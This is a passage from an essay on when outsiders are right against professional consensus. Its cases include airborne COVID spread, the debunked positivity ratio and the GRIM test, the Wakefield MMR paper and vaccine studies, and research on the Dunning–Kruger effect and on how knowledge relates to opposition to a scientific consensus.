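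A reviewer of the Greenhalgh study objected that infection control specialists sincerely thought they knew better and were interpreting what they saw through an outdated theory, not defending their status. The researchers replied that the beliefs were honest, but that honest scientists are slower to give up beliefs their standing depends on. Public documents aren't enough to determine whether status or the outdated theory mattered more. Both studies also come from people who took part in the dispute. Greenhalgh had argued publicly for airborne spread and was a co-author of the Jimenez paper, whose other authors include several of the best-known advocates.

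Randall and colleagues report that the WHO's infection control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission. The UK Inquiry's expert evidence was similarly divided. Infection control specialists Shin, Gould and Warne (2024) wrote *Infection prevention and control*, while Beggs (2024) covered the physics separately in *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission*. The Inquiry has recommended broadening the membership of the body that writes the British guidance. CATA considered the Inquiry's recommendations considerable wins but found the report somewhat confusing, and it still disagrees with the UK Health Security Agency about respirators.

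### Where outsiders were wrong

Some of the scientists who were right about airborne spread overreached on other questions. In June 2020 *Identifying airborne transmission as the dominant route for the spread of COVID-19*, co-written by the Nobel prize-winning chemist Mario Molina, described compulsory face coverings as "the determinant" of the pandemic's course worldwide. The researchers projected forward the trend in cases from before masks became compulsory in Italy and New York, and credited masks with the difference between the projected and actual cases. But both places had also locked down, and infections take time to show up in the figures. Epidemiologists and other scientists asked the journal to retract the paper, but it did not. Molina's group was probably right about the main route of infection, but its estimate of the effect of masks was unsound.

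*A guideline to limit indoor airborne transmission of COVID-19* (Bazant and Bush, 2021), by a chemical engineer and a mathematician, offered a formula that limits the number of people in a room multiplied by the time they spend there. It assumes that the virus mixes evenly through the room, which is reasonable for estimating the risk to a class that sits together all morning. However, anyone who concluded from the formula that distance doesn't matter would have repeated Langmuir's mistake in reverse, by forgetting that the air is most dangerous near the infected person.

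Outsiders who knew neither aerosols nor epidemics did far worse. In March 2020 Richard Epstein, a law professor, predicted about 500 American deaths from COVID-19, then said the figure was an error and should have been 5,000. In July Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had studied the curves of reported cases and deaths, predicted that the American epidemic would be over in four weeks with fewer than 170,000 deaths. More than a million Americans eventually died of the disease.

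A reader who went by general scientific distinction would have wrongly trusted Levitt, a Nobel laureate, over Morawska. Morawska had spent years measuring the particles that people breathe out, which were the subject of her appeal. Levitt was judging a field in which he had no such experience, a practice the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing.

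## Psychology: a part-time student and the positivity ratio

Aerosol scientists could challenge the WHO because they knew more than its advisers about floating particles. Nick Brown knew little psychology when he challenged one of its most popular results in 2011, but the mistake he found was in the mathematics.

The result came from Barbara Fredrickson, an American psychologist, and Marcial Losada, a Chilean management consultant. In a 2005 paper in *American Psychologist*, they claimed that people flourish, meaning they feel good and function well, when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to 1. Below that ratio, or above 11.6346 to 1, they said, people languish. They claimed that the same minimum applied to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Fredrickson rounded the minimum to 3 for a popular book, and Martin Seligman, who founded positive psychology,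 also promoted the ratio. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, counted 322 scholarly citations of the 2005 paper by April 2013.

### Where 2.9013 came from

The number comes from a model of heated fluid. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simplified equations for convection, the rolling motion of a fluid warmed from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

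dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how fast the fluid turns over, and Y and Z describe temperature differences within it. Each equation gives the rate at which one of these three changes. The numbers σ, b and r stay fixed, and r measures how strongly the fluid tends to convect. When r is low, the fluid settles into a steady state, but when r is above a threshold, it never settles, and a plot of its path looks like a butterfly's wings.

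In the 1990s Losada studied 60 business teams of eight people while observers behind one-way mirrors classified what they said. He redefined Lorenz's X as the balance between asking questions and arguing for a view, Y as the balance between "other" and "self", and Z as the ratio of positive to negative remarks. For r he used the number of links between team members, apparently counting a link when one person's remarks tracked another's. The best teams averaged 32 links, the middle ones 22 and the worst 18.

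Losada and Emily Heaphy turned r into a positivity ratio in 2004. Each wing of the butterfly has a gap in the middle, centred where Z equals r − 1. They took that value, subtracted 16, which was the starting value in their simulation, and multiplied by 3/8, because b was 8/3:

positivity ratio = (r − 1 − 16) × 3/8

For the best teams this gives 5.625, and the ratio they had observed was 5.614.

Fredrickson and Losada equated flourishing with chaos, so they needed the value of r at which the steady states become unstable, which is σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1). If σ is 10 and b is 8/3, r is about 24.7368, and the formula for the ratio then gives 2.9013.

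### Why the derivation fails

The arithmetic is correct, but Losada gave no good reason to think that emotions obey Lorenz's equations. In these equations, the present values of X, Y and Z completely determine what happens next. If a business meeting obeyed them, chance would play no part, nothing else would affect the mood, and nobody would be influenced by memories of what someone said ten minutes earlier. Losada published no measurements of X, Y and Z over time to compare with the model. His graphs were computer simulations of Lorenz's equations with new labels.

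He drew an analogy with convection, which depends on buoyancy and viscosity, writing that good teams worked in a buoyant atmosphere and poor ones in a viscous one. Brown and colleagues replied that, by the same reasoning, the physics of electric sparks would govern a team whose conversation was "sparky".

Even if emotions obeyed the equations, the figure of 2.9013 would depend on constants picked for convenience. An earlier researcher, Barry Saltzman, chose 10 for σ as an illustration, and Lorenz and Losada copied him. With σ at 16 the butterfly looks much the same, but the critical ratio becomes 4.17. The starting value of 16 that Losada and Heaphy subtracted has no better basis, because it doesn't affect the size or position of the butterfly. Subtracting it makes the formula match the teams' observed ratios, and Brown and colleagues suspected that this was its only purpose.

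The formula also fails for couples, to whom Fredrickson and Losada applied the result. Brown and colleagues inferred from Losada's vague definition that a link runs from one person to another. If so, two people can have at most two links, and the formula gives a positivity ratio of about −5.6. This is impossible because a ratio of two counts can't be negative.

Fredrickson and Losada also had data from 188 students, who reported their emotions every day for 28 days. Students classed as flourishing had an average ratio of 3.2 in one group and 3.4 in the other, compared with 2.3 and 2.1 for the rest. These averages fall on either side of 2.9, but also of 2.5 and 3.1. They suggest that flourishing people have higher ratios, but can't show that anything special happens at a particular ratio.

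### An email to a physicist

Brown had a computer science degree from Cambridge and had spent most of his career running computer networks for an international organisation in Strasbourg, according to The Week's *This is what happens when you blow a celebrated theory wide open*. He moved into human resources, met too many people selling dubious training courses, and went looking for methods backed by evidence. At about 50 he enrolled in a part-time master's course in positive psychology at the University of East London. In his first term, in autumn 2011, a lecturer showed a slide of the butterfly with the figure 2.9013. Brown asked a classmate with a science background about it, who only shrugged.

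On November 30 Brown emailed Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. Sokal was famous for getting a cultural studies journal to publish a nonsensical paper in 1996, and Brown had read his book on the misuse of scientific language. *Physics envy in psychology* (Sokal, 2015) reproduces parts of the email. Brown called himself a student with no qualifications, doubted that anyone would publish his criticism, and wrote, "I don't think that I'm a crank". He asked Sokal what he should do next.

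Brown's assurance that he wasn't a crank was weak evidence, since trisectors don't think they are cranks either. The two pages of mathematical criticism he sent with it were much better evidence, because Sokal could check each point against the published papers. Brown was also claiming only that one derivation didn't work, while the people he criticised said they had found a universal constant of human emotion, accurate to five digits.

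Brown also recruited Harris Friedman, a psychologist, and the three wrote a paper. They submitted it to *American Psychologist* on July 2, 2012, and the journal rejected it ten days later. They appealed to the editor-in-chief, and the journal reversed its decision within three hours. The paper appeared in July 2013. Colin Sparrow, a mathematician whose book on the Lorenz equations Fredrickson and Losada had cited, told ScienceNews that the critics were right.

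### What survived

The journal invited Fredrickson and Losada to respond, but Losada declined. In *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, Fredrickson (2013) credited the critics with raising important questions and said she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to defend Losada's mathematics on her own. She did not complain that Brown was an outsider, as some of the WHO's defenders later complained about engineers. She gave up the model but kept a looser claim, "higher is better, within bounds".

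The journal then withdrew the 2005 paper's mathematical model and the predictions based on it, but not the rest of the paper. Retraction Watch's *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern* reports that another journal later attached a formal warning to the 2004 paper.

The critics had never disputed that a higher ratio is usually better. That claim is much less surprising than the original, and it is partly true by definition, because the usual measures of flourishing include feeling good. Fredrickson also cited experiments in which people chosen at random learned to produce more positive emotions and then benefited in other ways, such as in their relationships. These experiments are better evidence that positive emotions help people, but they do not show that the ratio matters.

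Her evidence for a threshold was weaker. She cited a study in which students with ratios above 2.9 grew closer to their new roommates over four weeks, while those below it showed no change. But a benefit that rises steadily with the ratio could produce the same result if it were too small to detect in the lower group. Another study she cited, of 239 adults, is evidence against a universal threshold, because even languishing middle-aged and older participants had average ratios of about 3 or higher.

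She also cited a study of 595 Portuguese shop workers, whose creativity appeared to rise with their positivity ratio up to 3.6 and then fall. Sokal pointed out that supervisors rated creativity from 1 to 5, whereas a ratio can grow without limit, so the curve had to flatten somewhere. He replotted creativity against the share of emotions that were positive. Going from 1:1 to 2:1 raises that share from 50% to 67%, but going from 5:1 to 6:1 raises it only from 83% to 86%. On this scale the relationship was almost a straight line, with no sign of a sudden change. Brown and his co-authors accepted that they could not rule out a tipping point, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

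Some researchers have dropped the threshold. *From wisdom to efficacy*, a 2025 study of university students, treats the ratio as a continuous measure. But *The Role of Adolescents’ Personal and Social Resources*, a 2021 study, still describes 3 to 1 as the turning point between languishing and flourishing, and then notes that researchers have questioned whether any ideal ratio exists.

### Why nobody had objected

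The 2005 paper had been in print for eight years when the critique appeared. Its readers were mostly psychologists, who rarely study differential equations, and Fredrickson and Losada barely explained the ones they used. Anyone who wanted to check the derivation had to consult Losada's 1999 paper in a mathematical modelling journal, and that paper left out most of the reasoning. People who could have spotted the problem quickly had little reason to read about positive psychology.

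Everyone involved could also assume that someone else had checked the mathematics. Readers could trust the journal, and the journal could trust the authors. Fredrickson, whose name gave the paper much of its authority, relied on Losada for the mathematics. This explanation is an inference, since nobody has published an account of what the reviewers thought. But the psychologists were outsiders on the question of whether Lorenz's equations apply to emotions, and Sokal, a physicist, was the expert.

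Some academics had doubts. In 2008 three researchers who admired Losada's work wrote that they did not understand the reasoning behind his equations, but they kept building on it. According to Discover's *“Positivity Ratio” Criticized In New Sokal Affair*, Seligman warned in a talk that the figure might not hold universally. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had commented on a draft of the critique, objected when a newspaper presented Brown as the man who took on the academic establishment. Gelman (2014) was sure that most academics had never heard of the work and that many who had heard of it thought it was silly.

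If he is right, psychologists were less credulous than they appear from the citation count, but their private doubts did not help students like Brown, whose lecturers were still teaching the ratio. Researchers who think a paper is silly have little to gain from spending a year proving it, and Brown, unlike them, had no career in the field to protect.

### The GRIM test

Brown went on to do a doctorate in psychology at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, so he was no longer quite an outsider when he and James Heathers, a behavioural scientist, devised the GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test. They published it in *The GRIM Test* (2017). Almost anyone can use it to check whether an average in a paper is arithmetically possible.

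Suppose 20 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and the paper gives their average as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but an average of 3.47 would need a total of 69.4. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the paper contains a mistake.

The test works only on small samples. With 100 people or more, every average to two decimal places is possible. The same is true if 20 people each answer five questions and the researchers average all 100 answers. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of those, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained more than one. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections.

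An impossible average doesn't show what went wrong. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 could have ratings that add up to 66, and 66 divided by 19 is 3.47. The paper's only mistake would then be failing to mention the missing answer. A typing error or invented data could also produce an impossible average. The figure of one half applies only to the articles that Brown and Heathers could test, and can't be extended to psychology as a whole.

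Someone can apply the test without knowing anything about moods, so a psychologist can't dismiss the result by saying that the critic doesn't understand the field. For the same reason, the test can't show whether a study asked a sensible question or measured the right thing. Brown's criticism of the positivity ratio likewise left open whether positive emotions are good for people.

Within months, Jordan Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. According to Allard, who later worked on a simpler version, Anaya's method revealed many impossible results in the work of Brian Wansink, a well-known food researcher at Cornell University. In *The data thugs*, Marcus and Oransky (2018) credit Brown and Heathers with striking success in prompting retractions by publicly challenging suspicious data, although some scientists prefer to raise such problems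 privately.

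## Vaccines and genetically modified food: confident opposition to a consensus

The critics of the positivity ratio were right, and most of the outsiders in the earlier cases were at least partly right. People who say that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, or that genetically modified (GM) food is unsafe to eat, are wrong about the main question. Surveys suggest that many of them know less science than other people but think they know more. Professionals have this kind of outsider in mind when they assume that outsiders misunderstand their field. But the claim about MMR came from a hospital doctor, and a journalist did more than any medical journal to expose how he arrived at it.

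### Twelve children

In February 1998 the leading British medical journal *The Lancet* published *Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia, non-specific colitis, and pervasive developmental disorder in children* (Wakefield, Murch and colleagues, 1998), a paper on 12 children with bowel symptoms at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Wakefield and his colleagues reported that the children had developed normally and then lost skills such as language, and that the parents of eight linked the change to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. They wrote that they had not proved a connection, but Andrew Wakefield, the lead author, told a press conference that children should have the three vaccines separately.

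A study of twelve children could not have shown that the vaccine caused autism. About nine in ten British children had received it, so about 11 of any 12 autistic children would have been vaccinated even if the vaccine had no effect on autism. Children get their first dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice signs of autism in the second year of life, so in some families the two will fall close together by chance. The paper had no comparison group of unvaccinated children. Two vaccine specialists at the CDC made similar criticisms in the same issue of the journal, so a careful reader could have seen the problem on the day the paper came out.

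The parents were in much the same position as Polly Murray, who noticed an unusual number of arthritis cases in one town. They had seen something happen to their children, and it was reasonable to ask whether the vaccine had caused it. Answering that question, like answering Murray's, required counting cases among more children.

### What the large studies found

Denmark gives every resident an identification number, so researchers can link vaccination records to later diagnoses for the whole country. A Danish team's first study, published in 2002, covered 537,303 children, of whom 738 had an autism diagnosis. The rate of autistic disorder among vaccinated children was 0.92 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 1.24. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

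Critics replied that the vaccine might harm only a few susceptible children, or cause a sudden regression soon after the injection, and that a national average would hide both. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, tested these ideas on 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, none of whom had been in the first study. By 2013, 6,517 had an autism diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (margin of error 0.85 to 1.02). About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so even the top of that range would mean about two extra cases in every 10,000 children.

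The ratio was not reliably above 1 in any subgroup, including children with several other risk factors, or in any period after vaccination. The evidence is weakest for children who already had an autistic sibling. There were only 838 of them at the start, and their ratio was 1.15, with a range of uncertainty from 0.71 to 1.87.

The researchers did not assign children to groups at random, so the results could be biased. Parents who notice early signs of autism may delay the vaccine, which would make vaccinated children look healthier. That may be why the ratio was 0.73 when Hviid and colleagues stopped the count at age three, but 0.96 or 0.97 when they stopped it at five, seven or ten. This bias could hide a very small harm, but probably not one large enough for parents to notice in their own children. Hviid and colleagues also cite a 2014 review that included six earlier studies of MMR and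 autism, none of which found a link.

### What the journal missed

Epidemiologists had good evidence by 2002 against the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but their studies could not show what had gone wrong in Wakefield's paper. Brian Deer, a *Sunday Times* reporter with no medical training, discovered that a lawyer preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, and that some families of the 12 children in the paper were involved in the case.

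Deer took his concerns to *The Lancet* in 2004, and the medical establishment united to protect Wakefield, according to the medical news site Medical Xpress (2011). The journal agreed that Wakefield should have declared the legal work but rejected the more serious allegations. Ten of the 13 authors then withdrew the suggestion that MMR might be linked to autism.

The journal did not retract the whole paper until February 2, 2010, five days after a panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, ruled against Wakefield. Eggertson (2010) writes in *Lancet retracts 12-year-old article linking autism to MMR vaccines* that the paper had by then turned tens of thousands of parents around the world against the vaccine. In England, the share of children vaccinated by their second birthday fell from about 91% to 80% within six years.

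Deer then compared the paper with the children's health service records. The European Union's disease control agency, ECDC, notes in *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* that the two could not be reconciled. Three of the nine children whom the paper described as having regressive autism had no autism diagnosis, and five of the supposedly normal children had shown earlier developmental problems. Wakefield, who lost his licence to practise in 2010, denies fraud.

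The professionals were therefore right about the vaccine but slow to act on the paper. Reviewers normally trust a paper's data, as the reviewers of the positivity ratio paper seem to have trusted its mathematics. The editors would have been wrong to dismiss Deer for not being a doctor, because he did not need to understand bowel disease to find out who had paid for the research and whether the paper matched the records.

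### Do opponents know less?

Opponents of a consensus can be wrong without being ignorant. Political scientists surveyed 1,310 American adults to test whether error and ignorance go together on vaccines, and reported the results in *Knowing less but presuming more* (2018). They asked about the causes of autism, then asked respondents to compare their own knowledge of the subject with that of experts. Thirty-six per cent thought they knew at least as much as doctors, and 34% at least as much as scientists.

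Motta, Sylvester and Callaghan (2018) found in *Why vaccine opponents think they know more than medical experts* that 62% of the worst scorers on a knowledge test thought they knew as much as the experts, compared with 15% of the best scorers. People who thought this were also more likely to oppose compulsory vaccination and to want non-experts, such as celebrities, to have a role in vaccine policy.

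The study has a serious flaw, however. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* that the knowledge test included a question about the supposed link between MMR and autism. Anyone who believes in the link will get that question wrong and will probably oppose the vaccine too, so the survey partly measured the same belief twice. The confidence question has a similar problem. People who think doctors are wrong about what causes autism are bound to say they know at least as much about it as doctors do.

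In 2015 Pew reported that 88% of scientists, but only 37% of the public, thought GM food was safe to eat, the largest gap on any issue it had asked about. In 2019 Philip Fernbach, who studies consumer behaviour at the University of Colorado, and four colleagues published a survey of 501 American adults that avoided the first problem by using a general science test. People rated their opposition to GM food from 1 to 7 and said how well they understood it. They then judged whether 15 statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", were true, and could gain or lose up to three points on each.

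For every extra point of opposition, people scored 1.35 points lower on the test and rated their own understanding 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. The strongest opponents therefore scored about eight points lower than people with no opposition, on a scale from −45 to 45, but rated their understanding about a point and a half higher. By a rough calculation from the published figures, though, opposition accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores, so it is hard to tell from someone's strong opposition to GM food how much science they know.

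People might oppose GM food for reasons that no science test can measure, such as dislike of large seed companies. Fernbach and his colleagues repeated the survey with 537 people and asked for their main reason. Seventy-three per cent named safety or health, and the results for that group alone were almost the same. Surveys in the United States, France and Germany also found that stronger opponents claimed to know more, although only the American survey found that they reliably knew less. A study of gene therapy found the same pattern as the original survey.

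Climate change was the exception. Among another 499 people who answered the same questions about it, opposition to the scientific consensus was not reliably related to knowledge or confidence. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others extended the work to seven issues: climate change, GM food, vaccination, nuclear power, evolution, the Big Bang and homeopathy. Overall, the strongest opponents of the consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most. When participants could bet on how well they would do on the test, strong opponents were more willing to bet and won less money, which makes it less likely that they had exaggerated their knowledge only to defend their opinion. The pattern was weaker on politically divided issues, and climate change was again the main exception.

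Not every survey links confidence to opposition. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, a 2016 study, found that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. Confidence may go with strong opinions on either side. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* found it among both strong supporters and strong opponents of science. Fernbach's data hint at this too, since the people least opposed to GM food rated their understanding slightly higher than those with mild doubts did. Supporters' confidence is better founded, because they tend to do better on the tests.

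### The Dunning–Kruger effect

Researchers often attribute these results to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the least skilled people to overrate themselves the most. Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999 after testing Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic. On the logic test, the bottom quarter of students outscored only about 12% of the group on average, but thought they had outscored 68%. The best students slightly underrated themselves.

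Kruger and Dunning argued that unskilled people cannot see their own mistakes, because recognising a mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. Someone who doesn't know grammar, for example, will write incorrect sentences and not notice the errors. If they are right, professionals' assumption that outsiders misunderstand their field has a strong psychological basis, because the outsiders who know least would also be the hardest to persuade that they have anything to learn.

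But much of the Dunning–Kruger graph can appear even if everyone judges their own ability equally well. Suppose 100 students all know exactly half of a subject, so that each deserves 50 out of 100. The test is partly luck, so half of them score 40 and the other half score 60. Each student is slightly optimistic and predicts 55. The low scorers seem to have overrated themselves by 15 points and the high scorers seem to have underrated themselves by 5, although both groups are equally skilled and made the same prediction.

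This happens because of regression to the mean. A very low score on a test usually reflects some bad luck as well as low ability, and the students could not have predicted their luck. A researcher can remove the problem by using one test to identify the low scorers and a second to measure their performance, since luck on the second test should even out. Both groups would then average 50, and both would have overrated themselves by 5.

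A second cause is that most people have little idea how well they did on a test and make similar, fairly flattering guesses. McIntosh and colleagues describe a study of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about COVID-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Treating that rating as 70% makes the bottom quarter look overconfident by 35 points and the top quarter by 15. Yet when the visitors rated their certainty about each answer, the people who knew least were considerably less certain.

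Scores also have limits, so a student who deserves 95 out of 100 can guess too low by a wide margin but too high by at most five points. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their marks in a statistics exam. A model containing only random errors and these limits reproduced the pattern almost perfectly. The data therefore don't require a psychological explanation, though this result doesn't rule one out.

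Other experiments have tested whether low scorers are worse at judging their own answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated two of the original tests, on grammar and logic, with about 4,000 people each. They concluded that low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, found the same in 151 people solving visual puzzles. But the poor performers in that experiment were appropriately less confident than the good ones, and their weaker insight did not produce the familiar Dunning–Kruger graph.

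Whether the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artefact is still disputed. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* found that autistic participants judged their own reasoning more accurately than others did, and argued that an artefact would have affected both groups equally. This is evidence that some people judge themselves better than others, but weaker evidence that low ability causes overconfidence.

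Together, these experiments support a modest version of the effect. People who know little about a subject find it harder to spot their own mistakes, but most of them are not highly confident.

The statistical objection only partly applies to the surveys on vaccines and GM food. Fernbach and his colleagues sorted people by how strongly they opposed GM food, not by their test scores, so luck on a test can't explain why opponents rated their own understanding higher. If everyone in Motta's survey had given the same flattering answer, good and bad scorers would have been equally likely to claim they matched the experts, but 15% of good scorers and 62% of bad scorers did so. Some opponents do overestimate their knowledge, though the Dunning–Kruger effect may be a poor explanation of why.

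McIntosh and his colleagues measured confidence differently and got a different result. In January 2022 they gave 537 British adults a test of biology and probability, with no questions about vaccines, and asked them to rate their certainty about each answer. People who were sceptical about Covid vaccines knew less on average, as the assumption would predict, but they were also less confident in their answers. Only 24 people in the sample said they would refuse a Covid vaccine, so the results apply more to doubters than to committed opponents. A person can also be unsure about basic biology and very sure that a vaccine is dangerous. This may be true of a parent who has read about vaccine injuries for years and who may not see the biology as relevant.

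### When knowledge widens the gap

In 2012, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues published the climate change study that counts against the deficit model. They had surveyed about 1,500 American adults. Across the whole sample, people with higher science literacy were very slightly less concerned about climate change. Knowing more science went with more worry among people with egalitarian values, and with less worry among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom.

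Kahan argues that this is sensible for individuals, even if it is bad for society as a whole. One person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on it, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues can do that person serious harm. People who are good at reasoning can use that skill to defend their group's view.

He and his colleagues tested this with an arithmetic problem. About 1,100 people saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More of the cream's users got better in total, but only 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the cream did harm. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. This time, being good with numbers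 helped people a lot when the right answer suited their politics, but only a little when it didn't.

The pattern doesn't extend to every issue. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that educated and politically interested people were more divided than others about global warming but not about immigration, and gave more accurate answers on both. So knowledge can bring people closer to the facts on average while the camps move further apart.

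GM food has mostly stayed out of party politics in the United States. In Fernbach's data, liberals and conservatives opposed it about equally, and in both groups people who knew more were more accepting of it. The assumption that opponents misunderstand the science therefore has better support for GM food than for climate change. When a scientist tells a well-read climate sceptic to learn more science, the sceptic may already know a fair amount and use it to argue.

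### Critics in office

Vaccines are moving from the first kind of issue to the second. In 2019, 52% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2024 the Democrats' figure had hardly changed, but the Republicans' had halved to 26%. Changes in how much biology people knew can't explain a drop that happened almost entirely in one party.

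In February 2025 the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary, which put him in charge of the CDC. Kennedy is a lawyer who had led Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against many vaccines, and had long promoted the idea that vaccines cause autism. He says he is not against vaccines and wants better evidence of their safety. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, accusing it of conflicts of interest. His replacements included several prominent critics of vaccine policy, some of them doctors or scientists, so the dispute was no longer simply between professionals and outsiders.

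Until November 2025, the CDC told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. That month it changed the site to say that this statement was not supported by evidence, arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. In January 2026 the agency went from recommending that all children be vaccinated against 17 diseases to recommending it for 11, and kept the MMR vaccine among its recommendations. In March a federal judge put the new schedule and the committee appointments on hold while a lawsuit brought by doctors' groups continued.

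The website is right on one point. Researchers have studied a possible link to autism far more thoroughly for MMR than for some other vaccines that babies receive. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found too little evidence to decide either way about autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But no study can rule out an effect completely. It can only show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size, as the Danish studies did for MMR. If a claim were credible just because no study had ruled it out, nobody could call any vaccine or food safe.

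Researchers have also narrowed the remaining gap in the evidence. Many infant vaccines contain aluminium, and in July 2025 Danish scientists, again including Hviid, published a study of 1.2 million children that compared those who had received more of it with those who had received less. Children who had received more were no more likely to develop autism or any of 49 other conditions. Kennedy called for the journal to retract the paper, and it refused.

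Kennedy's appointment didn't change the evidence about MMR, but it gave him power over the CDC's advice and changed how professionals could respond to critics. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, published its own vaccine schedule, and several states followed the academy instead of the CDC. As a result, parents who wanted to defer to experts in 2026 had to decide which experts to believe.

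## How often the assumption is right

Outsiders were right about something in all seven cases and clearly wrong about something in six. The assumption fits opponents of vaccines and GM food best, but even in that case a reporter with no medical training noticed something a leading journal had missed.

| Case | What the professionals assumed | What outsiders got right | What outsiders got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
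| Mathematics and physics | Amateurs who send in proofs and theories have missed something basic | New tiles, and some Erdős problems | Every trisection, and most AI-written proofs |
| Economics | The public rejects economists' advice because it doesn't understand economics | Chinese imports hurt some towns for years, and a government may keep a carbon tax | Foreign aid was far too small to be holding back the economy |
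| Law | Only lawyers can give competent legal advice | Experienced nonlawyers did some routine cases as well as solicitors or better | Most workers thought an employer needs a good reason to fire someone |
| Farming and AIDS research | Farmers and patients had little to add on scientific questions | How hill sheep graze, and which trial rules patients would follow | Sellafield was not the main source of the caesium |
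| Infection control | Engineers and chemists don't understand how diseases spread | COVID-19 spreads through the air | Some overstated what masks had done, and others badly underestimated deaths |
| Psychology | Somebody qualified had checked the mathematics | The positivity ratio of 2.9013 had no valid derivation | No known error on this point |
| Vaccines and GM food | Opponents don't know the science | Wakefield had undeclared legal funding, and his paper didn't match the children's records | MMR does not cause autism, and GM food is safe to eat |

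### Remembered winners

These cases are not a random sample, so counting them can't show how often outsiders are right. Each is a dispute that somebody thought worth studying, and people rarely study a dispute that ended when a professor found the mistake in an amateur's letter.

Famous cases could greatly exaggerate how often outsiders are right. Suppose 1,000 outsiders challenge a field and ten are right. If historians remember nine of those ten but only one of the other 990, nine in ten of the remembered challengers were right, compared with one in a hundred of all challengers. When Edinburgh's anatomists rejected phrenology, its advocate George Combe compared himself with Galileo. The comparison still appeals to people whom experts have rejected, partly because Galileo is much better known than challengers like Combe who were wrong.

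Outsiders who were wrong become famous if they cause enough harm, as campaigners against vaccines have. Ordinary cases, in which an outsider made a small fair point or a dull mistake, are almost never recorded.

### What researchers can count

The base rate, meaning the share of all claims of a given kind that turn out to be right, would be a better guide than famous cases. Calculating it requires a complete list of the claims and a test that both sides accept.

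Proofs come closest to meeting those requirements, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. The share of claims that are correct depends heavily on the kind of claim. No claimed method for trisecting every angle exactly with ruler and compass is correct, and 6.5% of the AI-written solutions to Erdős problems that Google DeepMind checked were. But when Nick Brown and James Heathers obtained the data behind nine psychology articles that seemed to contain impossible averages, all nine had at least one real error. So a mathematician is usually right to expect a stranger's proof to fail, but a psychologist is probably wrong to expect the same of a stranger's complaint about an average.

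Policy judgements can't be counted this way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* that predictions in policy debates are usually too vague to be proved wrong. Suppose an economist says that a tariff might cost jobs, all else equal, and a union official says it won't. All else never stays equal, and "might" can mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If employment rises, the economist can say that the losses nearly happened or are still coming. If it falls, the union official can defend the opposite prediction in similar ways.

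Even if economists and the public agreed on the number of jobs affected, they could still disagree about whether saving a town's main employer is worth higher prices for everyone else, and no later event will settle that. So nobody can say what percentage of the public's objections to economists' advice have been right.

### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Where no one has counted how often the assumption is right, it helps to ask how good the professionals' own judgement is likely to be. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to answer this together. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied people whose intuition is excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they mostly agreed, though they had expected not to.

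Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted if they saw no problem with it. Other researchers in his tradition found nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, relying partly on signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

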